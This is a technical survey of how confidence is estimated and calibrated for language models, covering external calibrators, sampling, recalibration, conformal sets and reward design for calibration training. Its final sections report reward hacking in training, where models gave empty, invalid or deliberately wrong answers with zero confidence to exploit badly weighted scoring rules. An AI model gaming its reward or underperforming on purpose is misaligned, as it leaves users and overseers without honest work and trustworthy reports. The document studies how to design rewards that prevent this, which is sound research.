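Both predictors learned from one target model at a time, whereas *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, September 2026) learned from seven. The researchers collected 32,419 graded responses from Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi 3, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3.5 397B. The questions came from 20 benchmarks, eleven of which include images. Strong models rarely fail on easy tests, so the researchers favoured benchmarks where such models get between 20% and 80% right. They graded 15 of the benchmarks by matching answers and used GPT-5 mini as the judge for the other five.

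The calibrator is an open 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned with LoRA. Its prompt contains the benchmark's name, the target model's name, the question and the response, then asks whether the answer is correct. The confidence is the softmax probability of "yes" over "no". Training took two to three hours on four GPUs, and scoring a response takes about 0.1 seconds on one GPU.

The main test has 1,953 responses to questions that the calibrator had not seen in training:

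| Method | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence after Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
| Stated confidence and response length, combined | 0.649 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
| GPT-5 mini asked to judge the response | 0.532 | 0.257 | 0.110 |

Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.214 higher than that of the best single-pass method. Its ECE of 0.107 was worse than that of the recalibrated methods, but their low ECE means little because their confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. About 52% of the responses were right, so a constant confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.25. Recalibrated stated confidence lowered that score by 7%, and Pinocchio lowered it by 34%.

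Even with an AUROC of 0.863, Pinocchio would leave most responses for people to check. If a company wanted no more than 10% of its automatically sent responses to be wrong, it could send only 27% to 35% of responses automatically, depending on the target model.

The comparison with stated confidence probably doesn't cover the strongest models. Hayes and colleagues report it separately only for GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5. On the other four models' responses, Pinocchio had an ECE of 0.131 and an AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.595 for response length, the only baseline they report there. Stated confidence might be harder to beat on those models, since Claude Opus 4.6's was quite informative on ConfidenceBench. The prompt for stated confidence also asked for a single number, which did worse in Wang and Zhang's tests than asking for a full distribution.

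Pinocchio also worked on thirteen models whose responses it was not trained on, with AUROCs from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and an average of 0.814. For GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the calibrator was trained, AUROC was 0.804 on 380 responses. Pinocchio is therefore one of the few methods with a published result on a current flagship model that returns only text.

Training on weaker models seems to have been important for this transfer. With responses from only the four strongest models, average AUROC on eleven unseen models was 0.649. Adding GPT-5 mini raised it to 0.778, and adding GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 raised it to 0.814. Each step also added training data, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

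The probabilities transferred much less well than the ranking. On four unseen open models, ECE averaged about 0.26 before recalibration, and recalibrating on 100 labelled responses cut it to 0.08 or 0.06, depending on the method. Anyone who uses Pinocchio on a new model therefore still needs some labelled responses before taking its percentages literally.

### The benchmark's name

Removing the names of the benchmark and the target model lowered Pinocchio's AUROC from 0.863 to 0.813. Removing only the model's name lowered it to 0.850, so the benchmark's name seems to matter more. The benchmark's name is informative because the benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty. The target models correctly answered 17% of the expert-level text questions in Humanity's Last Exam and 88% of the college-level questions with images in MMMU.

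Knowing which benchmark a response comes from helps a lot in this test. Based on the accuracies that Hayes and colleagues report, a score that gave each response its benchmark's average accuracy would have an AUROC of about 0.75. The best baseline, which had no access to benchmark names, reached 0.649. A fairer comparison would give the baselines the benchmark names too.

Customers' questions aren't labelled by benchmark, and most companies ask questions that are more alike than those in these 20 benchmarks. Pinocchio's average AUROC within a single benchmark, 0.793, is therefore probably a better guide to how well it would work for them, but results varied widely. AUROC was 0.96 on LiveBench, a mixture of mathematics, coding and reasoning, but 0.65 on GPQA's graduate-level science questions and 0.56 on the image questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Each benchmark had only 58 to 125 responses,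 so the individual figures are rough.

Results on unfamiliar material are mixed. When the researchers left five benchmarks at a time out of training, average AUROC was 0.875 on those and 0.877 on the rest. But most of the omitted benchmarks were similar to some in the training set, such as other tests of mathematics with diagrams. Leaving out a whole domain hurt the ranking more and raised ECE to 0.27. About 100 labels from the new domain lowered ECE to 0.05 but didn't restore the ranking.

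Training also requires answers that someone can grade. A company could probably adapt Pinocchio to invoices or exam questions, where right and wrong are clear, but adapting it to strategy advice or long essays would be much harder.

### Sampling on hard questions

Hayes and colleagues also tested the sampling methods on difficult questions. They drew ten replies from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 700 questions from seven text benchmarks, where the model got only 21% right:

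| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.476 |
| SPUQ | 0.482 |
| Best graph score from Lin and colleagues | 0.553 |
| Best sampling method tested | 0.574 |
| Pinocchio | 0.811 |

Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.477 even with forty replies, so more sampling didn't help. The same code had an AUROC of 0.740 on TriviaQA, which makes a simple programming error unlikely. Semantic entropy was also close to guessing on Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 0.489. Access to Llama's token probabilities would not have solved the problem either, because the average log-probability of a response had an AUROC of 0.413.

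Pinocchio's lead in this table is misleading, however. Llama's accuracy ranges from 2% to 53% across the seven benchmarks, and scoring every answer with Llama's accuracy on its benchmark would give an AUROC of 0.81, the same as Pinocchio's. Comparing answers only within each benchmark removes the effect of these differences. On the four benchmarks where Llama got more than ten answers right, Pinocchio's within-benchmark AUROC averaged 0.75, compared with 0.56 for the best sampling method. Nearly all of that lead came from LiveBench and Humanity's Last Exam. On GPQA and chemistry questions, Pinocchio's AUROC was below 0.60, and the best sampling methods came within 0.05 of it.

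The failure of the sampling methods has at least two likely causes. The model often repeats the same wrong reasoning in every sample, and the small language model that groups replies by meaning, which was trained on pairs of short sentences, does badly on several paragraphs of reasoning. Extracting the final answer before comparing replies might fix the grouping, as Nakkiran and colleagues did when they reduced each reply to a short form. The test shows that the standard implementations fail on long, hard problems, but other implementations of sampling may do better.

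An untrained surrogate did poorly in a related test. Hayes and colleagues sampled five answers from Qwen3-VL-8B and used how much their meanings varied to estimate confidence in stronger models' responses to the text questions. AUROC was 0.467, slightly worse than guessing. Llama 2's uncertainty had carried some information about GPT-4's errors, but an 8-billion-parameter model may struggle with nearly every question in these benchmarks, so its uncertainty can't identify the ones that a much stronger model gets wrong.

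### Uncertainty or a grade?

Pinocchio estimates the chance that a particular response is right. It doesn't measure the target model's uncertainty, in the sense of how that model's probability spreads over the possible answers. Suppose one model gives an answer every time and another gives it once in ten tries. If both write it in the same words, and the prompt omits the models' names, Pinocchio gives both responses the same score.

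Pinocchio could in principle ignore the response and simply recognise hard questions. Hayes and colleagues checked this on 397 questions that some of the seven models got right and others got wrong. Within each question, a predictor that ignored the response would have an AUROC of about 0.5, unless the models' names helped it. Pinocchio's was 0.726. When the researchers put one model's answer under another model's name, Pinocchio's scores still separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.705. Pinocchio therefore uses the responses, though it separates answers to the same question less well than one would expect from its headline figure.

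The second model has probably learned to spot subtle signs of a wrong answer rather than to work out the solution. A version with 0.8 billion parameters, far too small to solve most of these problems, had an AUROC of 0.861 on text questions, about the same as the large version. Adding or removing words such as "maybe" changed AUROC by less than 0.02, so the model doesn't depend much on those words either. The signs it does use can mislead it. Many of the right answers that it scored below 0.1 were very short or had an unusual format, and the wrong answers that it scored above 0.9 were often plausible descriptions of images.

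The distinction between a second model's grade and a measure of the target model's own uncertainty hardly matters to someone deciding which answers to check. The grade can be just as well calibrated, and it may even be better because it can flag an answer that the target would repeat with complete confidence.

The distinction matters more when an update makes a model more accurate without changing how its answers look, because the estimates of a predictor that relies on appearance won't reflect the improvement. It also matters for questions with no agreed answer, such as which business plan to choose, where repeated samples can show that the model's recommendation changes but a grader has no labels to learn from.

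Choosing answers by their score carries a further risk, because it favours answers that merely look right. On a small scale, picking the highest-scoring response from three models gave 67.4% accuracy, 5.4 percentage points more than always using the best model. Picking from hundreds of candidates, or training a model to raise its score, would much more strongly favour answers that the predictor wrongly scores highly, and Hayes and colleagues report no test of either.

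## How are rough scores turned into usable probabilities, and how many labels does it take?

Stated percentages, agreement between samples and a second model's scores often rank answers fairly well but are on the wrong scale. Anyone with enough labelled answers can correct the scale, and the score doesn't have to be a probability. If a model was right 70% of the time when its semantic entropy was close to 0.90, a user can report 0.70 as the confidence whenever the entropy is close to 0.90. Histogram binning, isotonic regression and Platt scaling can all make this correction.

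### The hundred answers again

In the earlier example, 42 of the 60 answers at 0.9 confidence were right, as were 22 of the 40 at 0.6. Replacing 0.9 with 0.70 and 0.6 with 0.55 cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.14 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.225, but AUROC stayed at 0.58. The new scores don't help a reviewer find the 18 wrong answers in the higher-confidence group.

The ECE of 0 also overstates how well the correction works, because 0.70 and 0.55 are the accuracies of the same answers used to test it. Suppose they are also the model's true long-run accuracies. Labelling a different 100 answers would give slightly different values, with standard errors of 0.06 and 0.08, so a correction based on them would typically have a true ECE of about 0.05. Its measured ECE on another 100 answers would be about 0.08, because chance affects the test as well. A fair test therefore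 needs answers that were not used for fitting.

### Correcting stated confidence

Wang and colleagues, who studied ratings of qualities such as politeness, also tried to recalibrate the models' stated confidence, using up to 1,000 labelled texts per dataset. These are the averages for GPT-5 mini over nine datasets:

| Correction | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.533 | 0.485 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.256 | 0.249 |
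| Isotonic regression | 0.026 | 0.162 |
| Platt scaling | 0.031 | 0.157 |

Platt scaling removed most of the calibration error, but the corrected confidence was often nearly the same for every rating. Wang and colleagues call this "resolution collapse" and blame the correction. More likely, the stated numbers held little information to begin with. Platt scaling keeps the order of the scores as long as the fitted slope is positive, so it can't make them worse at ranking.

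They recommend temperature scaling instead because it keeps the scores more spread out, but their own results favour Platt scaling on both measures. Temperature scaling divides the logit by a positive number, so it can't move a probability across 0.5. If a model states 80% and is right 20% of the time, temperature scaling can lower the confidence only to 0.5, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. After temperature scaling, the stated confidence of all eight models had Brier scores between 0.247 and 0.258, so most of the scaled values were probably near 0.5.

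Wang and colleagues also tried a method that needs no human labels for training. They converted each GPT-5 nano rating and its stated confidence into class probabilities, then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict them. For a rating with 80% confidence on a ten-class scale, the chosen class gets 0.8 and the other nine share 0.2. ECE fell from 0.403 to 0.228 and the Brier score from 0.376 to 0.248. Platt scaling with human labels lowered both further for the same model, to 0.023 and 0.161.

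Temperature scaling makes more sense when a model states probabilities for a whole list of options, but it needs logits. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) points out that putting stated probabilities straight into the softmax distorts them. Probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 would become 0.50, 0.26 and 0.24 even at a temperature of 1, which should change nothing. The paper's method uses the logarithms of the stated probabilities as substitute logits. This returns the original probabilities at a temperature of 1 and gives 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15 at a temperature of 2. A stated probability of 0 has no logarithm, so the user has to replace it with a small positive number.

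### Scores with only a few values

Recalibration leaves tied scores tied, so a user can't always set a precise cut-off. In the 100-answer example, a reviewer with time to check 20 answers can't set a threshold that selects 20, because any threshold selects none, the 40 answers with the lower score, or all 100.

*Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs* (Beyazit, Navaneet and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem on eleven yes-or-no classification datasets, on subjects from sentiment to heart disease. Three models stated the probability that each item belonged to the "yes" class. Each used only 16 to 23 different numbers across all the datasets. The token probabilities of one of them, a 32-billion-parameter open model, took 41,671 different values. With Claude 3 Sonnet's stated numbers, a user could reliably adjust recall, the share of true "yes" cases the system catches,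 only in steps of about 45 percentage points.

When the prompt asked the open model for a more detailed calculation, extracting numerical features and combining them with a weighted formula, the number of distinct values rose from 28 to 179, but the ranking got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.79 to 0.66.

The simplest remedy that Beyazit and colleagues propose is to add random noise to each score:

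new score = stated probability + w × z, where z is a random number between 0 and 1.

If w is smaller than the gap to the next stated value, the noise breaks ties without changing the order of any other answers. The reviewer can then select 20 of the 40 answers at 0.6, but the selection is random, so on average 9 of the 20 will be wrong, the same 45% as in the whole group. The noisy score shouldn't replace the calibrated confidence, which is still 0.55 for every answer in the group.

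Two other versions use labels to train a small neural network that corrects the scores and sets the amount of noise. The table shows results on the eleven datasets combined. The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the scores separate "yes" cases from "no" cases across all thresholds (higher is better).

| Method | Model calls per item | Distinct values | Area |
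|---|---|---|---|
| One stated probability | 1 | 15 | 0.73 |
| With random noise | 1 | 18,673 | 0.72 |
| With noise and a learned correction | 1 | 20,596 | 0.74 |
| Two stated probabilities, with noise and a learned correction | 2 | 20,607 | 0.79 |
| Average of 20 stated probabilities | 20 | 2,291 | 0.78 |

Noise alone produced over a thousand times as many values but did not improve separation. Most of the improvement came with the second reply, which contains new information. The two-call version has an error margin of 0.05, so it probably matches the 20-call average rather than beating it. Once trained, it needs only a tenth of the calls, but training it took 20 replies per example.

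Beyazit and colleagues say they aim for finer control rather than better calibration. For someone deciding which tied answers to check first, a small amount of a surrogate model's probability breaks ties better than noise, because it is at least related to the question's difficulty.

### Different corrections for different questions

A correction that is accurate on average can still be wrong for every kind of question. Suppose the 60 answers at 0.9 confidence consist of 30 about state capitals, 27 of them right, and 30 citations of mathematical papers, 15 of them right. The corrected confidence of 0.70 is then 20 percentage points too low for the capitals and 20 too high for the citations.

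Multicalibration requires the confidence to be right within each group of questions as well as overall:

P(correct | confidence = q, group = g) = q, for every confidence q and group g.

Here it would give 0.90 to the capitals and 0.50 to the citations. With the other 40 answers still at 0.55, the Brier score falls from 0.225 to 0.201 and AUROC rises from 0.58 to 0.68. The ranking improves because the correction now uses the subject of the question as well as the score.

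Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, form the groups in two ways. One is to cluster prompts with similar meanings. The other is to have a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it involves mathematics. A prompt can belong to several groups, so correcting one group may upset another. The basic algorithm deals with this by repeating three steps:

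1. For every combination of group and confidence level, measure the gap between accuracy and confidence.
2. Find the combination that contributes most to the error, taking into account both the squared gap and the share of answers affected.
3. Shift the confidence of those answers by the gap, then measure again.

The algorithm stops once the error in every group is below a chosen limit, which is looser for smaller groups. It easily overfits because some combinations contain very few labelled answers. Detommaso and colleagues' improved version corrects larger blocks of answers at a time, such as all answers in a group below a certain confidence, and stops when the Brier score on held-out answers no longer improves.

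Tests of the improved multicalibration, which corrects scores using groups of questions, covered four open models and six question sets. The starting score was the probability a model gave to "True" when asked whether an answer was correct. Getting that probability requires logits, but the method also accepts other kinds of score. On MMLU, the Brier score was 0.305 before correction, 0.228 after a single correction similar to Platt scaling, and 0.225 after multicalibration. Results were similar on the other sets, where using groups lowered the Brier score by at most 0.004 more than the single correction did. Multicalibration also had a lower calibration error than the single correction in all 16 MMLU subjects compared, but the difference was usually small. A single correction is therefore a sensible place to start, with groups added when there are plenty of labels and some reason to expect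 large differences between kinds of question.

### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction uses labels for a different purpose. It returns a set of answers and guarantees how often such sets contain the right one. The user chooses an acceptable error rate α, and the guarantee is

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α.

The method needs a score for how unusual an answer is, for example 1 minus its frequency among repeated samples. Suppose a user has 99 questions with known answers and wants 80% coverage. The user scores the right answer to each question and takes the 80th lowest score, since (99 + 1) × 0.8 = 80. If that score is 0.7, the set for a new question contains every answer with a frequency of at least 0.3. For the earlier question where ten replies split six, three and one, the set would contain the two most frequent answers.

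Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, adapted conformal prediction to models that return only text. They calculate that estimating an answer's probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, would take 9,604 samples. Conformal prediction needs only a ranking of the answers, so a few dozen samples can be enough. With so few samples, many answers have the same frequency, and these ties make the prediction sets larger than necessary. Su and colleagues break the ties using the entropy of the replies and each answer's similarity in meaning to the most common one. In a test with 20 samples per question and 80% coverage, this reduced the average set from nearly 6.5 answers to 4.27.

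On TriviaQA with Llama 2 13B, the text-only sets reached 80.1% coverage with an average of 2.19 answers, slightly fewer than the 2.25 of a standard method using the model's logits. On WebQuestions, which contains questions people typed into a search engine, the text-only sets were larger than the logit-based ones at an error rate of 35% but smaller at 40% and above. Su and colleagues tested only open models, so results on commercial ones may differ.

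Sampling also limits the achievable coverage. If the right answer never appears among the samples for 30% of questions, no selection from those samples can exceed 70% coverage.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled and new questions are independent draws from the same distribution, and it holds only on average. Suppose half the questions are easy, with one answer per set and 98% coverage, and the other half are hard, with five answers per set and 62% coverage. Overall coverage is 80%, but the set for a hard question has only a 62% chance of containing the right answer. If only one answer can be right, each of the five has, on average, about a 12% chance of being correct.

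An 80% guarantee therefore doesn't mean that a particular answer has an 80% chance of being right, even when it is the only one in its set. Sets can be useful to a doctor who will investigate each possible diagnosis, but a program that must decide whether to send a single answer needs a calibrated probability.

### How many labels?

In histogram binning, estimating a bin's accuracy with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 84 labels if that accuracy is near 70%, because √(0.7 × 0.3 / 84) = 0.05. Ten equally filled bins would take about 840 labels, and ten confidence levels in each of 20 separate groups would take about 16,800, which is why multicalibration overfits so easily. Platt scaling can work with far fewer labels because it fits only two numbers, and Pinocchio's developers recalibrated it for new models with 100.

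Checking the result can take more labels than fitting the correction. An independent researcher, Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, derives how fast the error in an estimate of ECE can shrink:

error ≈ (Lε / m)^(1/3), up to a constant.

Here m is the number of labelled answers and ε is the share of answers the model gets wrong. L limits how quickly the gap between accuracy and confidence can change as confidence changes. With L = 1, a gap of 0.05 at 0.8 confidence can grow to at most 0.15 at 0.9 confidence.

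The cube root comes from choosing a bin width that balances two errors. With B bins, gaps that cancel within a bin cause an error of up to about L/B, and chance causes one of about √(εB/m). More bins reduce the first error but increase the second. Setting the two equal gives B = (L²m/ε)^(1/3), and substituting this into L/B gives the formula. Because the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, halving it takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many to halve the standard error of an accuracy estimate.

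For a model that is wrong 15% of the time, with L = 1 and the unknown constant set to 1, the formula gives:

| Labels | Error in ECE | Standard error of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.114 | 0.036 |
| 250 | 0.084 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 0.053 | 0.011 |
| 8,000 | 0.027 | 0.004 |

Wang treats differences in calibration smaller than such values as noise. By this standard, the ECE of about 0.012 that Guo and colleagues reported on CIFAR-100 after temperature scaling is too small to verify. These thresholds are approximate because the theory doesn't fix the constant. The proof that no method can do better also assumes that most confidence scores lie near the model's accuracy, and it leaves a logarithmic factor unresolved.

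Coarse scores have an advantage here. If a model only states 0.9 or 0.6, each value gets its own bin, so errors at different scores can't cancel out within a bin. The error then shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many labels. Users can get the same rate with continuous scores if they choose which answers to label based on the model's confidence, instead of labelling a random sample. Wang tested this on three models with MMLU questions, and 2,000 labels chosen this way gave errors of 0.008 to 0.009.

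Better models are harder to check in one respect. If the error rate falls from 16% to 2%, the formula's estimation error only halves, so it becomes four times as large relative to the error rate. At an error rate of 1%, 100 labelled answers contain one mistake on average, which is too few to show whether the model's confidence falls when it is wrong.

Wang also argues that measuring calibration requires labels, because a calibrated model and a badly overconfident one could produce the same answers and confidence scores. This is a worst-case result, so his claim that self-evaluation provides "exactly zero information" is too strong in practice. Agreement among samples often carries information about correctness, but labels are still needed to measure how much.

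### When the questions change

Suppose capitals and citations each made up half of the questions answered with 0.9 confidence during fitting, but later 10% are about capitals and 90% about citations. The model still gets 90% of the capitals and 50% of the citations right, but its overall accuracy at 0.9 confidence falls from 70% to 54%, so the corrected confidence of 0.70 is now 16 percentage points too high. Separate corrections of 0.90 for capitals and 0.50 for citations would still be right, but they would also fail if the model's accuracy on either kind changed or if users began to ask about something else.

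Conformal sets are also vulnerable to changes in the mix of questions. In the earlier example, raising the share of hard questions from 50% to 80% lowers coverage from 80% to 69%. Su and colleagues leave such changes to future work, and Detommaso and colleagues warn that their guarantees don't apply to prompts distributed differently from the labelled ones.

After Detommaso and colleagues fitted a single correction to all of MMLU, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from about 25 to 8 percentage points on medicine, but only from 30 to 26 on religion. These figures are square roots of the average squared errors they report, and chance inflates them for subjects with few questions. Even so, a company that fitted its correction on a broad test and then handled mostly questions like the religion ones could be left with nearly all of the original error. Multicalibration only reduced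 the gap on religion to 25 points, perhaps because none of its groups matched the subject.

Pinocchio likewise lost much of its calibration on an unfamiliar domain, and labels from that domain restored it. It is therefore best to fit the correction on labels from a random sample of the questions users ask, and to check it on a fresh sample from time to time. Sixty new labels at one confidence level would usually reveal a gap of 16 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. It would take about 340 labels for a gap of 5 points to be twice its standard error.

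## How is a model fine-tuned for calibration, and what has that achieved?

Recalibration can't separate answers that share a score. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it could teach the model to give wrong answers lower scores than right ones. It requires access to the weights, or a provider that will train the model for a customer.

### The first experiments

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a language model with a small added output layer to predict whether it would answer a question correctly before it wrote anything. They trained it on the share of the model's sampled answers to each question that were correct. The predictions were good on familiar kinds of question and carried over partly to new kinds, where they were less well calibrated.

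In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Stephanie Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to follow its answer to an arithmetic problem with a confidence such as "90%" or "high". They set the target confidence to GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem. The model was still moderately well calibrated on types of arithmetic it had not seen in training.

*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) points out that neither group taught its model to act on uncertainty. Its own method trained models to refuse questions they couldn't answer.

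### Learning from graded answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, used the simplest possible label, right or wrong. They collected graded answers to about 20,000 questions from 16 public datasets, using Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat version of each. They then trained three kinds of predictor on the grades:

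- **Probe.** A small network reads the model's last hidden layer and predicts whether the answer is right. The model's own weights don't change.
- **LoRA.** The same network reads the same layer, but LoRA adapts the hidden states to the task.
- **LoRA with a prompt.** The model reads the question and the answer, followed by a question about whether the answer is correct. The confidence is the probability of the token that stands for "yes".

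They tested the predictors on MMLU, once with the usual four answer options and once without them. The probe was enough to beat methods that need no training when the options were given, but good results without the options required LoRA, and LoRA with a prompt worked best.

During training, Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty for moving the model's predictions away from those of the original. The penalty reduced average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.299 to 0.108. AUROC hardly changed, at 0.702 without the penalty and 0.716 with it.

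About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the untrained methods. Results kept improving with more answers, but the gains shrank after about 5,000. Platt scaling needs fewer labels but, unlike this training, can't improve the ranking of answers.

The predictors also transferred fairly well to new subjects and question formats. The training questions included almost nothing from the social sciences, yet confidence estimates were about as good on those subjects as on others. LoRA with a prompt, trained only on multiple-choice questions, did better on open questions than a probe trained on open ones.

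Good calibration was harder to achieve on programming. On 62 easy coding problems, training raised AUROC for all three models tested, from 0.66 to 0.85 for Mistral 7B. Mistral's ECE fell from 0.70 to 0.21, but ECE rose slightly for the other two models, to 0.46 and 0.56. These figures are rough because Llama 2 7B solved only two of the problems.

To test whether a predictor was merely recognising hard subjects, Kapoor and colleagues kept the grades in the training data but replaced the answers with wrong ones, so only the questions could be informative. The resulting predictor was about as good as a probe but clearly worse than a predictor trained on the real answers. The full method therefore learns something about how answers fit questions, as well as which questions are hard. It also doesn't depend on self-knowledge. Mistral 7B predicted Llama 2 7B's errors better than Llama 2 7B did,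 which is why external calibrators can work on closed models.

This kind of training can't reduce accuracy, because the original model still writes the answers and the trained version only grades them, but it requires switching between two sets of weights. Training by reward avoids this by teaching one model to both answer and grade.

### A reward for honest confidence

Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning. The model writes many replies to each question, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. The score is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess scores as high as a careful solution, and a wrong answer gets the same score whether or not the model was sure of it.

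Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q after its answer, and they subtract a Brier penalty from the usual score. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

reward = y − (q − y)².

Take the penalty first. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected value of the penalty term is

E[−(q − y)²] = −p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

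The model can't change the last term by choosing a different stated confidence q. The term −(q − p)² is never positive and reaches zero only when q equals p, the model's true chance of being right, so the model does best by stating p. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

The score for correctness is worth p on average. When the model states q = p, the total expected reward is therefore

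p − p(1 − p) = p².

Since p² rises with p, the model still scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If one answer has a 0.6 chance of being right and another has a 0.3 chance, a model that reports those chances as its confidence scores 0.36 on average for the first and 0.09 for the second.

Without the score for correctness, the ranking reverses. The same two answers would earn −0.24 and −0.21, and a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, the maximum. Damani and colleagues trained a model this way. As the formula predicts, it wrote empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its ECE and accuracy were both 0.

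The weight k on the Brier penalty also matters. The expected reward for honest confidence is p − kp(1 − p). At k = 2, this is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so the model would earn more on hard questions by answering wrongly on purpose. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this "confidence reward hacking" and shows that the Brier version avoids it only when k is at most 1.

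The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty has no upper limit, so no fixed reward for correctness can prevent it from sometimes favoring deliberate errors. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, a deliberate error earns a higher expected reward than a real attempt whenever p, the model's chance of being right, is below about 0.65. Damani and colleagues tested this on a guessing game with five options, in which the model could also give an invalid answer. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave the invalid answer almost every time and got nothing right. The model trained with the Brier score had an accuracy of 34.4% and an ECE of 0.02.

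The danger may be smaller on ordinary questions. Damani and colleagues saw no deliberate errors when they used the logarithmic score on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% using the Brier score. Tan and colleagues later reported that models do exploit unsafe rewards on practical datasets, but only on some questions.

### Results at 7 billion parameters

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed to answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be uncertain. They then tested it on HotpotQA questions with all the necessary text, and on six other datasets covering general knowledge, mathematics and science.

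| Version | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

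The calibration reward lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on HotpotQA and did not lower it on the other datasets. ECE fell to almost zero on familiar questions. On unfamiliar ones, it was less than half that of the model trained only for correctness, but at 0.21 it was still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

Discrimination improved less than the fall in ECE might suggest. A constant confidence of 0.62 on HotpotQA would have a Brier score of about 0.235, and the calibration-trained model's score was 0.21. The average token probability of the answer, from the model trained only for correctness, ranked HotpotQA answers slightly better than the calibration-trained model's confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72. Its ECE was 0.36, but Damani and colleagues don't report its ECE after recalibration. Someone with access to token probabilities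 and some labels might have got similar results on HotpotQA without calibration training. The case for training is stronger on the other datasets, where the AUROC of token probability was only 0.60.

The results were less favourable when the model was trained on mathematics. The calibration reward cut ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10 and barely changed accuracy (72.7% instead of 72.9%). A separate classifier had the same ECE but ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. On other subjects, ECE was 0.25 with the calibration reward and 0.49 without it, while accuracy was 50.9% with it and 52.5% without it.

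One variant was first trained on 500 worked examples of how to analyse uncertainty. It had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field, probably because of its mathematics training. Adding a sentence to the prompt that warned against this raised accuracy to 49.8%. Part of the drop was therefore a formatting fault, which can't be seen from average accuracy alone.

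Damani and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from the reward or from writing about uncertainty before stating a number. Most of it came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to write an analysis of its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis, and its replies were 113 tokens long instead of 249.

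The method worked less well on a newer model. On Qwen3-8B, the calibration reward lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.23 and raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.58. AUROC rose more on the unfamiliar datasets, from 0.62 to 0.71. In the work by Wang, Luo and colleagues, a calibration reward had improved the same model's ECE but not its AUROC.

### Changes to the reward in 2026

Tan and colleagues give a helpful interpretation of the reward for correctness and calibration, based on a quiz proposed by Kalai and colleagues. A right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 0.75. A model that states a confidence of q is in effect choosing to answer at every threshold below q. Averaging its points over all thresholds, with weight 2(1 −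 t), gives

1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one,

which is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

Other weights give other safe rewards, and some of these penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence. One gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If the true chance is 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.13 and stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.05, whereas under the Brier version either lowers it by 0.04. Stating 0.7 is still best under both. Training never reaches this ideal exactly, and in Tan and colleagues' experiments the models tended to err in the direction that the reward penalised less. A hospital might therefore prefer a reward that penalises overconfidence more, so that the model tends to err towards doubt.

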